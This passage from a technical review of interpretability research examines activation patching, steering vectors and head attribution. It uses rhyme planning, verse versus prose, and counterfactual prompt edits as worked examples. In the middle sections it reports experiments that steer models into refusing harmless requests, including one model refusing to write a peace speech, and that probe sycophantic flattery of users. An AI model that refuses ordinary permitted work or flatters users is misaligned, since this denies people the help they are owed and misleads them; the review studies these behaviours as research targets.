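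The bootstrap also fails when every pair gives the same result. Patching the newline in one layer of Gemma-3 12B never produced the new rhyme. Resampling five zeros always gives zero, so the reported interval is 0% to 0%, as if there were no uncertainty. A standard interval for no successes in 100 independent lines extends to about 4%.

The 63% is also the highest rate across 62 layers, and choosing the best of many results tends to overstate an effect. Patching every layer at once gives 67% without that choice, so the overstatement is probably small.

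### Five heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3 27B. They patched the heads in layers 27 to 45 one at a time and found no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. The top three put at least 95% of their attention on that word.

Patching the top one, two or three heads still did almost nothing. Patching the top five made the new rhyme appear in 46% of lines, which is 73% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream. All five are in layers 28 and 30. Patching MLP layers at the newline had no effect.

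Patching a single head may have no visible effect because the other four still supply the original rhyme. Counting rhymes in sampled lines is also a coarse measure. If a patch raises the probability of the new rhyme from 0.01% to 1%, the logits change a lot, but 100 sampled lines may not contain the new rhyme.

A head's output at the newline may reflect more than the last word, so Ma and Rui also used path patching. They changed only the last word's residual stream, recorded the heads' resulting outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into the clean run. With the same five heads, this gave the new rhyme in 57% of lines, or 90% of the full effect. Five prompt pairs are too few to read much into the increase from 46%. Control sets of heads, including randomly chosen ones, gave 0%, which is stronger evidence that these five heads carry the rhyme. Adding more heads didn't help, and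 with 15 the rate fell to 32%.

The selection could still have missed some heads. The researchers ranked them by attention to the last word, so a head that picks up the rhyme indirectly would rank low.

### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, studied the same question without matched pairs. They used a steering vector, which a researcher adds to an activation during generation to push the output in a chosen direction. To steer from one rhyme family to another, they calculated:

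$$v = 1.5 \times (\text{mean activation, new family} - \text{mean activation, old family})$$

Each average covers 85 opening lines, so the vector should capture what the lines in a family have in common. The researchers added it at a single token, either the last word or the newline, and chose the layer where it worked best. They tested 23 models with one to 32 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. For each rhyme family, they used 20 new opening lines and sampled the second line 50 times for each.

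Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. Ma and Rui also steered at the newline in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3 27B and got the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of lines. They again found no effect at the newline in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

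Jacopin points out that these steering vectors vary about tenfold in size between models, so using the same multiplier may disturb some models much more than others. Patching has no multiplier to set, and its results agree with those from steering on the three largest models, so a poor choice of multiplier is unlikely to explain the missing newline effects.

Gemma-3 27B can get the rhyme from either the last word or the newline, which makes this an "or" circuit. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the newline or to both, and the model still rhymed well unless both were blocked. A failed newline patch in another model therefore does not rule out that the model can use the rhyme at the newline. It may use the last word's rhyme when the two differ.

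### Regenerating the last word without the first line

Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model predict the missing word. For example, the prompt might be only "And stood for years, enduring every", where the missing word is "trick". Without the first line, the prompt no longer shows which rhyme to use. If the model still produces a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, the wording of the second line must favour that family.

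All the models beat chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme almost as often as unsteered lines led back to the original one. In one case, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The word "golden" suits "light" much better than "sing".

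Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in a similar test on Qwen3, but they left the first line in place. The model could then get the rhyme from that line however the second line was worded, and this may have hidden a modest effect. Removing the first line makes the test more sensitive.

But the test doesn't show how early the planning starts. In the "golden light" example, the model could have chosen the ending only a few words in advance. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that read the rhyme from the first line. These heads usually affected the next word only towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, patching just these two heads recovered 59 to 93% of steering's effect on the next word.

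The steering vectors may also encode topic as well as rhyme sound. Opening lines that end in "-ight" may often be about night or light, and a second line about the night is more likely to end in "night" even if the model has no plan. Maar and colleagues rewrote the training lines for families in which one word dominated, but this wouldn't remove a shared topic.

The regeneration results show that the wording of a line often suits its rhyme, but not that a small model chooses the rhyme at the start of the line. The paper's conclusion that models with only one billion parameters plan their rhymes therefore depends on a broad definition of planning.

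### Testing the Claude result on small models

Jacopin tested the Claude 3.5 Haiku result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and divided it into three claims:

- Editing the features for a rhyme word works at only one position.
- That position is the newline before the line.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

Only the first claim held. Jacopin tried seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and each had a single effective position. In six, it was the final token of the prompt, and in the seventh, the token before that. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the edits worked where the model was about to write the rhyming word. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in one combination and 0.85 in another, but stayed below 0.01 in the other five.

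Even the concentration of the effect at a single position may have little to do with rhyme. When Jacopin injected random features, most also had their greatest effect at the final token, each raising the probability of its own top word. A change there directly affects the next prediction, while a change at an earlier token has to pass through attention first. However, the random features never raised a word's probability above 0.003, so the strength of the two largest effects does depend on the rhyme features.

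For the third claim, Jacopin classified every active feature at several positions. Features that pointed to the coming rhyme were no more common at the newline than in the middle of a line.

A model that is about to write the rhyme has nothing left to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at a newline and had the model write the whole next line. When "around" was injected at the newline, Gemma 2 2B began the line with that word in 703 of 720 cases. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still has the original rhyme.

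This experiment also showed that rhyme-family scoring can count a word that the intervention itself inserted as a success. At first, the edit seemed to increase the number of lines ending in the new rhyme from 21 to 38, but some of these lines had "around" at both the beginning and the end. When Jacopin excluded lines where the injected word appeared before the end, the count fell from 20 without the edit to 4 with it. Jacopin planned this recount only after seeing the data.

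### Replacing the whole newline in a small model

All of these edits depend on finding the right features, so Jacopin finally patched the newline's entire residual stream in Gemma 2 2B. The prompts were pairs of unfinished four-line poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which the fourth line had to rhyme with. Jacopin ran seven combinations of prompts with three random seeds each and generated 60 lines per run, for a total of 1,260.

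With every layer patched, 11 lines ended in the new rhyme, compared with 4 without a patch. If the patch had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time. The original rhyme still appeared in 384 lines with the patch, and in 357 without it.

Jacopin calculates that the experiment could detect the new rhyme in as few as 1.4% of lines. The model rhymed correctly only 28% of the time without a patch, so a complete transfer would probably have produced the new rhyme about that often, twenty times the threshold. But the calculation treats the lines as independent, and seven combinations of prompts are a small sample of possible poems. Given these results, a large effect is very unlikely, but a small effect on some rhymes remains possible.

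The newline activations differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the word before the newline. With the patch, 33 lines opened with the other poem's rhyme word, compared with 4 without the patch. The information could influence the next word, but it had no clear effect on the rhyme at the end of the line.

Jacopin couldn't repeat the test on Llama 3.2 1B, which rhymed in at most 8% of lines on prompts of this form. A model has to rhyme fairly often before a patch can measurably change its rhymes.

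### Possible explanations for the difference from Claude

Lindsey and colleagues could change Claude's rhyme only by intervening at the newline, but in most open models intervening there has little effect. Model size alone can't explain the differences among open models, because the newline matters in Gemma 2 9B and not in Llama 3.1 70B. Jacopin's results on small models are still consistent with size playing a role, and size may matter within a family, since the effect in Gemma-3 is absent at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion. Instruction tuning isn't the cause in the Gemma models, as Maar and colleagues found the effect in the base versions too. None of the studies identifies what Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3 27B have in common that the other models lack.

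The way researchers find features could explain why some feature edits fail. Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a word the model had written, while Jacopin searched for features that make a rhyme word more likely. Jacopin's method favours features that act on the next word and could miss a plan stored in another form. But the way features are found can't explain the failed patches, because patches don't depend on features.

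Prompts that stop just before the rhyme, like those in Jacopin's first tests, give the model no chance to plan ahead, but the later tests in which the model wrote a whole line gave the same result. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used Claude's carrot prompt on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" mattered only just before it wrote that word. The same method found planning in some of the model's answers to programming problems, so it can detect a plan in this model. The result from one poem could still depend on the prompt, but Ma and Rui also found large differences between models given the same prompts.

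The disagreement may also arise partly because the edits in Claude targeted particular words, such as "rabbit", while the patches in open models changed a rhyme sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light" at the newline, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3 27B. The newline in these models therefore seems to hold the sound more reliably than the word. Even where the patch works, this is a weaker result than the one for Claude.

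Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation for the small models but doesn't claim to have proved it. For larger models such as Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the main alternative is that the newline holds a backup copy of the rhyme. Researchers could test this by blocking attention from the second line to the last word of the first. If the model still rhymes, it can use the information at the newline.

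## Verse, prose and other long answers scored as a whole

A program can check a rhyme by looking at one word at the end of a line, but whether an answer is verse or prose, or criticism or flattery, depends on the whole text.

Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), a method from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, scores whole answers. It patches between two nearly identical prompts, but uses two complete answers written by the model itself instead of two one-token answers.

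### Two prompts and two full answers

For verse and prose, the procedure is:

1. Write two prompts that differ by one word, such as "Respond in prose. What is time?" and "Respond in verse. What is time?"
2. Let the model answer both. The prose answer might begin "Time is the unstoppable flow of events" and the verse answer "River without end".
3. Run the model on the prose prompt again, with one head's output replaced by its output on the verse prompt.
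4. With the patch in place, feed the model each of the two answers and record how probable it finds them.
5. Repeat for every head, and average each head's score over many questions.

Copying activations from the verse prompt into the prose prompt is a form of denoising, because the verse prompt produces the behaviour under study. The copied activations come from the prompts, whose tokens align, so the tokens of the poem and the paragraph don't have to align.

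The score for a head h is:

$$\text{score}(h) = \log P(\text{verse answer} \mid \text{prose prompt},\ h \text{ patched}) - \log P(\text{prose answer} \mid \text{prose prompt},\ h \text{ patched})$$

The log-probability of an answer r is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt p and the tokens before it:

$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_{t} \log P(r_t \mid p,\ r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

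The researchers call this score the head's indirect effect. Strictly speaking, an effect is a change, and the formula doesn't subtract B, the score that the same two answers get without a patch. Subtracting B wouldn't change the ranking of heads, because B depends only on the prompt and the answers, so every head's score would shift by the same amount. The ranking by average score wouldn't change either, provided that the researcher tests every head on the same pairs.

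Suppose the log-probabilities for one pair are as follows:

| | Verse answer | Prose answer | Score | Score minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −60 | −20 | −40 | 0 |
| Head 1 patched | −52 | −22 | −30 | 10 |
| Head 2 patched | −58 | −20 | −38 | 2 |
| Head 3 patched | −66 | −32 | −34 | 6 |

The last two columns both rank the heads in the order 1, 3, 2, but the subtraction makes the numbers easier to interpret. Patching head 1 makes the verse answer about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely relative to the prose answer. Without the subtraction, head 1's score of −30 can look like evidence against it, because the prose answer is still far more likely.

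Head 3 is a false positive. Patching it made both answers less likely, but it lowered the likelihood of the prose more, so head 3 ranked above head 2, even though only patching head 2 made the verse more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to look at the two logits separately also applies to whole answers.

### What length and supplied text do to the score

Because the score sums log-probabilities over tokens, a difference in length between the answers can look like a head's effect on style. If a patch lowers every token's log-probability by 0.05, a 128-token prose answer loses 6.4 and a 30-token poem loses 1.5, so the score rises by 4.9 even though the head has nothing to do with verse. Dividing each answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens would bring the change to zero.

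GCM's formula doesn't divide by length. The researchers give the length of the contrasting answers as 128 tokens, which should limit the problem when both answers are that long. But verse is often shorter. In one of their examples, the model explains sorrow in 31 words of prose before steering and in 12 words of verse afterward. However, if the first few words decide the style, dividing by length dilutes their contribution in a long answer.

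The other source of distortion is teacher forcing. While the researcher ranks the heads, the model predicts each next word of a fixed answer instead of generating its own. After "River without end, time flows", even an unpatched model will probably assign high probability to more verse, since the text so far is verse. Most of a head's score may therefore come from the opening words, and a head that keeps a poem going once it has started could score close to zero.

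The score also depends on the probability of one particular poem, which a patch might hardly change even if it makes the model much more likely to write verse in general. Averaging over many questions helps, because a head that promotes verse should raise the probability of most of the poems, unlike a head that promotes the word "river".

Averaging helps less when the changed word also appears in the answer. To study refusal, the researchers pair "Instructions to plant a flower" with "Instructions to plant a bomb". A head that only passes on the subject of the request would make a refusal that mentions bombs more likely, without contributing to the decision to refuse. Every refusal pair changes the subject, so this could repeatedly inflate the same head's score.

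A researcher could avoid these problems by letting the patched model write and then judging the result. In an earlier workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues point out that such judgments take a lot of resources and give only coarse feedback. Patching each of 1,000 heads separately on 50 questions would produce 50,000 answers to judge. Most of the verdicts would probably be the same as without a patch, much as Ma and Rui saw no change in the rhymes when they patched one head at a time. Measuring log-probabilities can detect much smaller effects.

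### Five ways to choose the heads

The researchers compared patching with two other versions of their method and two baselines.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each patch would change the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities. With 1,000 heads, 50 pairs and two answers, running every patch takes 100,000 passes through the model, while the estimate takes only a few passes per pair. The paper's formula subtracts the verse activation from the prose one, which would reverse the ranking, but the good results suggest that the error is only in the notation.

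Knockouts are zero ablations, so they don't use the second prompt's activations. Scoring them still requires that prompt's answer, because the score compares the two answers as before.

A knockout on the prose prompt can miss a head that patching finds. Suppose a head outputs 2 on a prompt for verse and 0 on a prompt for prose. Patching changes its output on the prose prompt from 0 to 2, which may well make the model write verse. A knockout leaves the output at 0, so it has no effect. Heads score highly under knockouts when their normal output favours the prose answer.

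The first baseline ranks heads by the accuracy of linear probes. For each head, the researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of prompt and answer using the head's output at the last token. High accuracy indicates that the head carries information about style, whether or not the model uses it. The second baseline picks heads at random.

### Testing the choice by steering

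To test a ranking, the researchers steered the top heads while the model answered the original prompts, and checked whether the new answers had the intended property. They used three ways of steering:

- **Adding a difference.** They added a steering vector to the head's output: its average on the verse prompts minus its average on the prose prompts, multiplied by a steering factor α.
- **Overwriting with an average.** They replaced the head's output with its average on the verse prompts, multiplied by α.
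- **A trained edit.** They trained a small module to change the head's output so that the model would give the verse answer to the prose prompt. This method is called representation fine-tuning (ReFT).

Besides turning prose into verse, the researchers tried to make models refuse harmless requests and to make them less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter the user. In each sycophancy pair, both prompts present a haiku and ask for a critique, but the user writes "I love this haiku" in one and "I hate this haiku" in the other. Each of the three tasks has 50 pairs of prompts, and the models generate their answers without random sampling.

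The researchers used three older chat models, Qwen1.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B. They tested each model on three tasks, with five ways to choose heads and three ways to steer them. For each combination, they tried ten steering factors (1 to 10) and twelve shares of the heads (each whole percentage from 1 to 10, then 50% and 100%). This made 16,200 settings (3 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 10 × 12) and 810,000 answers.

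The sycophancy task may not measure sycophancy, because a model that criticises a haiku because the user hates it is still agreeing with the user. The heads that GCM finds could be ones that encode the user's opinion, and steering them could make the model behave as if the user disliked the poem. Its reviews would then be harsher, but it would be just as inclined to agree with the user.

### A language model as judge

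Llama 3.1 70B judged the 810,000 answers because there were too many for people to read. It gave each answer separate ratings for the intended property, relevance to the question and fluency. An answer counted as a success only if it got the top rating on all three, so a garbled poem or a refusal on an unrelated subject did not count.

One person then labelled about 200 answers for each type of judgment.

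| Judgment | Agreement with the annotator | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Written in verse | 95.5% | 0.91 |
| Relevance | 89.3% | 0.79 |
| More hesitant than before (refusal) | 84.0% | 0.68 |
| More critical than before (sycophancy) | 82.4% | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 82.4% | 0.65 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. With balanced labels, two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so 82.4% agreement gives (0.824 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.65.

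These figures support the judge most strongly on verse, which is also the most clearly defined property. There was only one annotator, so the figures don't measure how much people would disagree. They also apply to each judgment separately, while a success depends on all three.

For the other two tasks, the judge compared the answers from before and after steering and rated whether the new one was more hesitant or more critical. An answer that hesitates and then complies can therefore count as a successful refusal, and the researchers acknowledge that some did. They still found their criteria stricter than the common practice of searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". In one genuine refusal, the steered model declined to write a speech promoting peace on the grounds that the speech might glorify violence.

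The steered answer always came first in these comparisons. If the judge favours the first answer, every success rate is too high, but the ranking of the five methods should be less affected.

### How patching compared with knockouts

In the paper's first version, heads chosen by activation patching and heads chosen by attribution patching both had an average success rate of 0.40. Probes averaged 0.34, random heads 0.27 and knockouts 0.26. The first three rows below break these averages down by steering method, using the paper's results for each model and task.

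| Steering method | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a difference | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Overwriting with an average | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Trained edit | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| All methods | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Heads chosen by knockout did no better than chance overall, but their results varied greatly with the steering method. They did better than heads chosen by probes or at random when the researchers added a difference, and far worse when the researchers overwrote the heads with an average.

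Overwriting favours patching because the two operations are almost the same. Patching ranks heads by what happens when a verse activation replaces a prose one, and overwriting then replaces prose activations with an average verse activation. The comparison therefore shows that patching is better at choosing heads to steer, but not that it is better at finding the heads a model needs to write verse. To test the second claim, a researcher would have to disable the chosen heads on the verse prompts and see whether the model wrote prose instead.

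All these averages include settings that were bound to fail, such as a weak vector on 1% of the heads. With the best settings, the researchers reached a success rate of at least 80% by steering no more than 5% of the heads, except for refusal in SOLAR. But they picked the best of many settings using the same 50 prompts they had used to choose the heads and build the vectors, so these rates are probably optimistic.

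Across 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, activation patching beat knockouts in 21, lost in three and tied in three. It beat random heads in 24 and probes in 18. The paper's significance tests give far smaller p-values than tests on these counts would, because they treat 3,240 settings as separate observations. Many of those settings differ only in a slightly higher steering factor or a few extra heads, so they are far from independent.

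Most of the exceptions involve verse. When the researchers added a difference to heads in Qwen, knockouts led with 0.36, compared with 0.30 for attribution patching and 0.28 for activation patching. When they overwrote the heads with an average, probes led activation patching by 0.45 to 0.20 in Qwen and by 0.33 to 0.13 in SOLAR. With a trained edit in OLMo, random heads scored 0.43 and heads chosen by activation patching scored 0.33. Training the edit apparently made up for a poor choice of heads.

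Attribution patching is a sensible default here, since it matches activation patching with a small fraction of the compute. The exceptions are large enough that a researcher studying one property of one model should still try more than one method.

### New prompts

The researchers tested the best settings for adding a difference on prompts from other datasets, with 100 prompts per task and three repetitions. Refusal succeeded 40 to 80% of the time on ordinary harmless requests, depending on the model. Verse succeeded 20 to 80% of the time on creative writing prompts from Reddit.

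Sycophancy transferred worst, at 10 to 30%. It had been the easiest task on the haiku prompts, where steering a random 3% of the heads could reach 100% success. The new prompts came from experts stating opinions about language technology. All 50 original pairs used the same sentence about loving or hating a haiku, so the vector may be specific to opinions about poems, or even to that sentence.

### Does it matter which heads are steered?

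The researchers also added the difference, without multiplying it, to every head in the model. On the original prompts, this often worked about as well as adding a stronger vector to a few selected heads, and it sometimes worked on new prompts too. For these tasks, a researcher who only wants to change the model's behaviour may not need to select heads.

Steering the smallest sets of selected heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, while steering all heads with the unmultiplied vector caused very little loss. This is probably because a small set has to be steered more strongly. In the best settings for adding a difference, the researchers multiplied the vector by 6 to 10. Steering every head sometimes made answers less fluent or less relevant, and the researchers expect it to work less well for finer distinctions or several properties at once, though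 they didn't test this.

A few heads may carry the style even if steering all heads works, because a vector added to all heads also reaches those few, and the rest of it may do nothing. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) likewise treats steering as a problem in which only some activations transmit the effect. However, the success of steering all heads undermines the inference from successful steering to the conclusion that the steered heads are the ones that carry the style.

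Successful steering at a chosen location is informative only if steering elsewhere would fail. On the haiku prompts, random heads often worked, so we learn little about the selected heads from a high success rate. The results for verse in SOLAR are more informative. Heads chosen by patching averaged 0.46 when steered by adding a difference, compared with 0.13 for random heads, with the same numbers of heads and the same steering factors. This is good evidence that the selected heads influence verse more than most heads do.

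Steering a model into writing verse shows how to control it, but is still not evidence that the model normally uses the steered activations to decide between verse and prose. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of this kind of experiment, explains why. Suppose an activation has the value 3 on every input. Patching it from any other prompt replaces 3 with 3 and has no effect, so the activation can't carry the choice of style. Yet adding 10 to it may make the model start writing verse.

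This objection applies less to GCM than to steering alone, because GCM selects heads by patching in values that the model produces on a verse prompt. The objection still applies to the steering test, where the researchers multiply a vector by up to 10.

Attention heads in later layers may also produce much of a steering vector's effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied refusal using activation patching across several tokens. They found that different steering methods use functionally interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. The vectors mainly change what attention heads copy from a position and hardly affect which positions the heads attend to. Knowing where a vector enters the model therefore explains only part of its effect, and identifying the circuit it acts through may be more useful.

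### Patching against a blank answer

GCM still needs a second prompt that draws out the opposite kind of answer. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a method called clean-to-clean patching, which needs only one prompt and no known right answer:

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Add padding tokens, which fill space without adding content, to the prompt until it is as long as the text with the response. Run the model on it and store the activations.
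3. Run the model on the text with the response, and replace one activation with the stored one from the same position.
4. Measure how much the model's predictions of the response change.

The padding aligns the two texts, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The comparison is between a model that has written this response and one that has written nothing. A large change means the model needs the patched component to reproduce its own response.

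This contrast is very broad. If the response is a poem, the components that matter will include those for English grammar, the poem's subject and line breaks, along with any that handle rhyme. The method can't separate them because the blank text lacks all of these features. A long run of padding is also unlike most of what a model reads, so some of the measured effect may come from unnatural activations, as with zero ablation.

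Sun scores the change token by token. For a prompt p and a response t* with n tokens, the score is:

$$\text{next-token score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}\big(P(t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i})\ \|\ P_{\text{patched}}(t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i})\big)$$

Each prediction is conditioned on the supplied response, so this is teacher forcing again. Unlike GCM's score, this one doesn't measure a shift towards a particular answer, so it includes any change in the predictions, whether or not that change is relevant.

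Sun also defines a joint-token score, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses. Calculating it exactly usually takes too much compute, because it averages over every response the unpatched model might write. For example, suppose a patch changes the prediction of the second word by 0.1 nats if the first word is "Rivers" and by 0.5 nats if it is "Time", and the unpatched model starts with "Rivers" 75% of the time. The second word then contributes 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2 nats to the joint score. The next-token score for a response that starts with "Rivers" includes only the 0.1.

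If the supplied responses are random samples from the unpatched model, the next-token score averaged over many of them approaches the joint score, so sampling several responses to the same prompt gives a better estimate. But neither score measures what the patched model would write on its own. GCM uses steering and a judge to test that.

### What a stable circuit may reflect

Sun uses clean-to-clean patching to measure circuit stability, which is how similar a model's important connections are across parts of a task. The idea is that a model with a general method should use the same connections throughout.

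The task is to judge whether a statement about sport is plausible. "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is not, because Cazorla plays football and touchdowns are scored in American football. Sun split the questions into five random groups, scored every connection in the model on each group, and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, with over 1.5 million connections, and Gemma 2 9B, with over 720,000.

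Patching so many connections one at a time would be impractical, so Sun used attribution patching with integrated gradients. Ordinary attribution patching takes the gradient at one point and assumes that the effect grows linearly. Sun instead averaged the gradient at five points between the original activation and its replacement.

In both models, the rankings agreed significantly more and accuracy was higher when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Sun hypothesizes that a chain of thought breaks a problem into smaller parts, which lets the model reuse the same components, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

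Sun acknowledges one difficulty, that the five random groups are samples of the same task rather than different parts of it. Their rankings would differ only by sampling noise if each group were large enough to represent the whole task. The experiment therefore measures how much the scores vary between samples.

Written reasoning could reduce that variation without changing the mechanism. A response with reasoning has many more tokens than a direct answer, and the score sums over all of them, so random differences between questions are more likely to cancel out. Much of the reasoning also repeats the same kind of sentence, such as one naming a player's sport, and predicting similar sentences should involve similar connections. Repeating the experiment with equally long responses that contain no reasoning would show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

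## Constructing the missing comparison

A researcher can get a closer comparison than a blank response by editing the prompt, contrasting the model's successes with its failures, or replaying the random draws that produced a text.

### Searching for the edit that matters

Writing a corrupted prompt by hand requires a guess about what causes the behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automate the guessing with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

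1. Run the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sample 30 responses to each.
2. Have another language model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent (a language model that plans and runs its own experiments) propose causes and test them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, it samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
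4. Have a separate judge rate how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one conversation, Gemma-3 27B had to explain an animation script containing this function:

$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor r \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

Here r is a random number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the bracketed part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and was wrong about the range in 26 of 30 responses.

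When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't affect the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma therefore seems to have relied on what the names imply instead of working through the arithmetic.

The same procedure works on creative writing, because it needs only a judge that can recognise the behaviour, not a one-token answer. In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt caused a model to turn a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

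Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits and don't treat the agent's explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. Renaming the parameters lowered the error rate from 87% to 3%, so it counts as changing the behaviour.

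With 30 responses per prompt, the upper threshold is much more reliable than the lower one. If two prompts each produce a behaviour half the time, their measured rates will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50. An edit with a moderate effect can therefore be classed as having no effect.

The researchers also filter out edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift for no clear reason, such as a heroine's name that may change from Sarah to Anna after almost any edit to the prompt.

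### Can activation-reading tools predict the effect?

Karvonen and colleagues used these edits to test three tools for interpreting a model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, much like a transcoder, but reconstructs that activation instead of an MLP's output.

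Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone, whether the model under study was Gemma-3 27B or Qwen3 8B. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The tools usually detected both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Some outputs were useful, including one for randomNum that mentioned a random integer "between min and max", but others were misleading.

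This negative result doesn't cover activation patching. The researchers excluded patching and steering because an agent that can intervene on the model could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its outcome.

### Turning an edit into a pair for patching

The renaming experiment shows that the parameter names matter, but not which heads or layers carry their influence. A researcher could find out by patching between the two versions of the script. The version with "max" and "min" is the clean prompt because the error is the behaviour under study.

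The token positions align if each of the four names is a single token. Many other edits delete text, which shifts every later token. In one case, the agent removed the instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold" from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Replacing it with a neutral line that has the same number of tokens would keep the positions aligned, but the researcher would have to check that this also removes the behaviour.

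Scoring is a bigger problem, because sampling responses for every patched head takes a lot of compute. It would take less to supply the start of an explanation, such as "randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to", and compare the logits of the next token. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the two tokens to compare are "9" and the first "1" of "11".

The researcher would first have to confirm that the model prefers "9" with the original names and "1" with the new ones. The fall to 1 error in 30 doesn't guarantee this, because a response that never mentions the range also avoids the error. The comedy has no such deciding token, so the researcher would need to use the whole-answer scores used for verse and prose.

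Even with aligned tokens and a clear score, the pair may not isolate the suggestion of a range, because "a" and "b" are also less meaningful names. The names "upper" and "lower" can serve as a control, like the sums that change the numbers but keep an intermediate value fixed. If an activation represents the idea of a range, patching it from the "upper" and "lower" version into the "max" and "min" version should change little, and patching it into the "a" and "b" version should bring the error back.

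CHIVE can find a pair only if the behaviour depends on something in the prompt that an agent can edit. When a model makes a mistake partway through a proof, for example, the prompt may contain nothing to change. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to design an edit that isolates a suspected cause.

### A direction from right and wrong answers

The contrast can also come from the model's own correct and incorrect answers. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) use this contrast to find attention heads that improve answers to maths problems. They ask the model for a direct answer to each problem, grade it, and store every head's output at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins.

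For each head h, they average the outputs separately for problems the model got right (μ⁺) and wrong (μ⁻). The correctness direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

$$\theta_h = \frac{\mu_h^+ - \mu_h^-}{\lVert \mu_h^+ - \mu_h^- \rVert}$$

Steering a head means adding ασₕθₕ to its output, where θₕ is the direction, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength.

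Every head has such a direction, even if moving along it does nothing to the answer. To choose heads, the researchers therefore look at the first token of the model's responses. Right answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with "$", which opens a formula. The score measures how far steering a head would push the first token towards the openings of right answers:

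$$s_h = (p^+ - p^-) \cdot W_U W_O^h \sigma_h \theta_h$$

The vectors p⁺ and p⁻ give the frequency of each first token among right and wrong answers, respectively. W_O converts the head's output into its contribution to the residual stream, and W_U converts that into logits.

Suppose "To" opens 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while "$" opens 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The differences are 0.4 and −0.4. If steering a head raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of "$" by 0.25, the head's score is 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.25) = 0.3.

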